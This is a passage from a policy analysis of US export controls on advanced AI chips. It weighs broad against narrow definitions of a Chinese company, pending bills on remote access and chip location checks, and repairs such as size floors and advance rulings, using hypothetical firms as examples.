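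The rental test covers Harbour more clearly than the headquarters test does, because it includes indirect access whether or not Harbour has a Chinese parent. The headquarters test applies if the seller knows that the chips are "destined for" a Chinese-headquartered company, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Harbour could argue that this test doesn't apply because the buyer is Harbour, a Singaporean company. Regulators can't enforce either test if nobody discovers the contracts.

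Ipoh Games is probably the most harmless of the four, but the headquarters test clearly covers it. The toy group holds the majority, so it is an ultimate parent even if a company can have only one. If the studio wants one server with eight H100s to animate its characters, the supplier should expect a refusal. Even if the toy group sold all its shares, the studio would still need a licence in Malaysia because of the five-country rule.

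Merlion's status under the headquarters test depends on where its founders run the company. Moving every engineer to Beijing wouldn't change that status, but it might change if the founders spent a few more months a year there. Prairie's Shanghai team can't receive an H100 without a licence, but it can use the company's H100s in Chicago over a network. Prairie's rental cell is marked "probably" because a subsidiary in Shanghai might count as a Chinese company.

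The last row is the same for all four because running a program on a chip doesn't release the technology for making the chip. Adding a test based on engineers' nationality would restrict Prairie and Merlion but not Harbour, which can hire Singaporeans.

### The case for broad coverage

Companies can easily change the facts that a narrow rule depends on. Manus moved from China to Singapore in a few months, and Huawei still had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the restrictions six years after BIS listed it. If a rule depends only on where a company is incorporated or who holds its shares, a determined buyer can get around it for the cost of legal work. Matthew Axelrod, the former head of export enforcement, made this complaint about subsidiaries in 2025.

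Civil and military uses are also hard to separate. BIS justified the November rule by saying that advanced models could support, among other things, weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. Twenty former officials and other experts had made a similar argument in a July 2025 letter that opposed letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China. They included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They warned that such chips would support autonomous weapons and surveillance as well as consumer products.

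This is a good argument against trusting a buyer's promise of civilian use, but it is little help in judging how much a particular buyer could add to China's military capacity. Ipoh Games could in principle hand its server to the Chinese military, but the server's eight H100s would add almost nothing to what the military can get inside China, whereas Harbour might be buying thousands.

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, defended the November rule as a way to close off "indirect access", Stan reports. He cited smuggling through Southeast Asia and remote access from data centres in other countries.

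Trade statistics offer fairly strong evidence of smuggling. According to *No Red Flags*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), China reports that the servers it imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category includes ordinary servers, which China can buy freely, but the average price of the units from Malaysia and Indonesia was about $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many were AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. They also estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough power for roughly a million H100s.

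The statistics don't show which shipments had licences, but some probably didn't. As in the Megaspeed case, smuggling is a better argument for inspections than for a broader definition of a Chinese company. The five-country licence may help by making BIS review a sale before the chips leave. But Nanos and colleagues believe the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China.

### The case for narrow coverage

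American chip companies worry most about losing customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS in March 2025 that export controls were pushing customers around the world to suppliers outside the United States and provoking retaliation. The industry earns about 70 percent of its revenue from overseas sales. The association asked the government to find out how far foreign competitors were replacing American technology that customers had "designed out" of their products, and whether earlier controls had achieved their aims.

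Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. But the government meant to reduce those sales, so the fall isn't evidence against covering fewer companies in Malaysia or Brazil. The cloud companies Microsoft and Oracle had a more relevant complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted sales even to countries that posed little risk.

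Some evidence on third countries has emerged since November 2026. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the remote access rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't ship servers already on order, and that banks have paused loans. The $12.58 billion doesn't measure collateral damage, because delayed deals may still go ahead and much of the business was probably meant for Chinese tenants.

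Operators are also finding other uses for the chips. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone up for sale, that Asian data centres are seeking American customers, and that rents for the B300 have fallen by about 7 percent in a month. That is a modest fall for such a sudden loss of customers, but it may still be enough to bankrupt an operator that borrowed heavily, relying on one Chinese contract.

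Another argument for narrow definitions is that restricted customers will turn to foreign substitutes. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead*, cites a New York Times report that Huawei is now central to China's AI effort. The newsletter's illustration also shows the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months, so in Parekh's account the curbs both help Huawei and slow Chinese AI developers. Companies in China would turn to Huawei under any serious control, broad or narrow. The definition matters more for buyers elsewhere, and Huawei had few chips to offer them in 2025. The argument will become stronger if Huawei's production grows enough to supply data centres in countries such as Brazil or Malaysia.

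Allied and friendly governments resent being treated as suspects. The European Commission objected in 2025 to a rule that put most EU members in the second tier, and Malaysia's Anwar Ibrahim has rejected limits on investors from outside the United States. Washington can reduce this resentment by sharing the work of controlling exports. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes how the December 2024 rules rewarded countries such as Japan and the Netherlands with exemptions for adopting similar controls. Malaysia has less to offer because it lacks records of who is buying its chips, but it could earn an exemption by keeping them.

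China has threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule. It has its own 50 percent ownership rule for rare earths, so it has little basis for objecting in principle to the reach of such rules. But its countermeasures could still be expensive for companies, as the Nexperia dispute was for carmakers.

Broad definitions may also be unfair to companies that relied on the old rules or have no ties to the Chinese state. Parekh (2026) argues in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* that the US government itself had chosen most of the data-centre route through Malaysia. Operators who read BIS's published opinions had good reason to think so. For a company like Ipoh Games, supporters of broad coverage reply that Chinese law can compel any Chinese owner to cooperate with the intelligence services. That is true of a toy maker as well as an AI laboratory, so it doesn't help BIS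 decide which of them to worry about.

On this evidence, broad coverage seems right for large amounts of computing power and hard to defend for a few servers.

### The bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republicans and two Democrats back the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still described the act as forthcoming legislation.

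The bill would give BIS a power without specifying which companies BIS must restrict. The term "foreign persons" is very broad. It would include a French bank, and also Prairie's engineers in Shanghai if they are Chinese citizens, even though their employer is American. BIS would have to write a narrower rule, and could reuse the headquarters test with all its problems.

The bill could also give BIS some control over data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still legally build these centres and use them from abroad. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) expects that cloud companies will need to do more customer checks and keep better records of individual transactions.

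The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had moved or gone to another user. BIS could then identify chips in the wrong place without having to decide whether the buyer was Chinese.

One way to verify location is to time a signal. A trusted server in Singapore sends a coded question, and the chip signs an answer that no other chip could produce. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the longest possible distance is:

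```
distance = 300 km per millisecond × round trip ÷ 2

Round trip of 10 milliseconds:   300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km
Singapore to Beijing:            about 4,500 km
```

A chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can't be in Beijing. The method would therefore show if Harbour's chips had gone to northern China, although it wouldn't distinguish Singapore from Johor, across the strait. It also wouldn't show that a developer in Beijing was using chips that had stayed in Singapore. The two bills deal with different problems, so neither makes the other unnecessary.

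Location checks can also hurt sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia has publicly opposed building back doors or remote shut-off switches into its chips. A location check is much less intrusive than a shut-off switch, but foreign buyers may not trust an American company's assurance that a chip contains only a location check.

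### Ways to repair a definition

BIS could keep a broad definition and reduce the harm to companies the definition covers by mistake. BIS has already tried most of the obvious ways to do this in one part of the chip rules or another.

| Repair | Tried in the chip rules? |
|---|---|
| General licences | Yes, including standing permission for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China |
| Grace periods | Yes, including 90 days for data centres that already served Chinese companies |
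| Size floors | Yes for rented chips, but not in the headquarters test or the five-country licence |
| Advance rulings on a firm's status | Only for chip designers and packaging companies |
| Certified separation from a parent | No |
| Appeals | Partly, through requests to leave the Entity List |
| Expiry dates | Mostly on relief from restrictions, not on the restrictions |

General licences work best when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check the conditions. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes an exception for limited exports to less advanced chip plants under strict conditions. BIS's January 2026 policy on H200-class chips required buyers to screen remote users and an independent laboratory to test every shipment. Applicants also had to list remote users that were located, or had an ultimate parent headquartered,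 in China, Russia or six other places. BIS could offer data centres in the five countries a general licence on similar terms, so that a careful operator in Malaysia would no longer be worse off than a careless American one.

Grace periods have been either too short or too vague. Data centres may not get their licences before the February deadline. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the May 2026 relief gives no timeline, so an operator can't tell a lender how long it will last. The February deadline would be fairer if it were suspended once an operator had filed a complete application.

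A long grace period also gives the government time to change its mind, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

Size floors look the most promising because harm depends so much on quantity. In the earlier calculation, suppose that BIS applies the broad definition only to large orders. It now covers 15 harmless customers, suppliers check 100 customers in all, and the rule misses three risky ones:

```
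Broad with a floor:   3h + (15 × 0.4) + (100 × 0.005) = 3h + 6.5
```

This rule beats the narrow rule if each missed customer does more than $0.5 million of harm, and beats the broad rule if each does less than $58.5 million. But if risky buyers learn to split their orders and the rule misses seven of them, the total is 7*h* + 6.5, which is worse than the narrow rule at any level of harm. To catch split orders, BIS would have to add up each customer's orders from all its suppliers, which no single supplier can do.

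Chip makers have also asked for minimum thresholds. In the same 2025 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to stop presuming that chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors were controlled AI chips. It also sought an exemption for prototypes from several designers who share a wafer to split the cost, possibly limited to 600 unpackaged chips or ten wafers per batch for each user. These requests are sensible because a foundry can count wafers more easily than it can trace a designer's owners. The association offered to leave out chips with high-bandwidth memory or similar connections if BIS was worried about packaging companies combining small chips into powerful ones.

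Merlion would benefit most from an advance ruling. It could show BIS its board minutes and travel records once, then give every supplier the same answer. The association explains that packaging companies already apply for approved status by requesting an advisory opinion, but the rule left unclear whether approval covered their subsidiaries. A ruling on a company's headquarters would need to make this clear, and to expire if the owners or managers changed. It should also protect suppliers who rely on it in good faith, or they will keep refusing customers they are unsure about. Harbour probably wouldn't apply, because it would have to lie to BIS.

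Ipoh Games' status is already clear, so a ruling wouldn't help it. One option is certified separation, in which a parent keeps its profits but gives up control over the chips. The Defense Department has long used such arrangements for contractors with foreign owners. American directors run the sensitive business, and the owner agrees not to interfere. For chips, an independent auditor could check who logs in and whether the hardware has moved. This improves on Lenovo's proposal to exempt companies that a Chinese parent doesn't manage, because the parent couldn't quietly take over after delivery. Volvo Cars, which also has a Chinese majority owner, could afford yearly audits, but a studio that wants one server could not, so Ipoh would need a size floor below which the rules don't apply.

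Appeals would help less than they appear to. A company can ask to be removed from the Entity List, and an applicant can appeal within BIS if BIS refuses a licence. But a customer whose supplier never applied for a licence has no official decision to challenge. An advance ruling would give that customer a decision to challenge.

BIS tends to put expiry dates on relief, such as the Korean plants' annual licences, so companies must keep proving they deserve it. BIS could take on the burden of proof itself by letting a restriction lapse unless it publishes reasons for renewal. Satellite makers waited 15 years for Congress and the agencies to correct an overly broad list. Putting an expiry date on the whole headquarters test would be risky, because Chinese buyers could wait for it and a missed deadline would reopen the 2025 gap. The five-country licence requirement is a better place to start.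 BIS could renew it one country at a time, based on evidence of diversion there. It has not yet published such evidence for Brazil.
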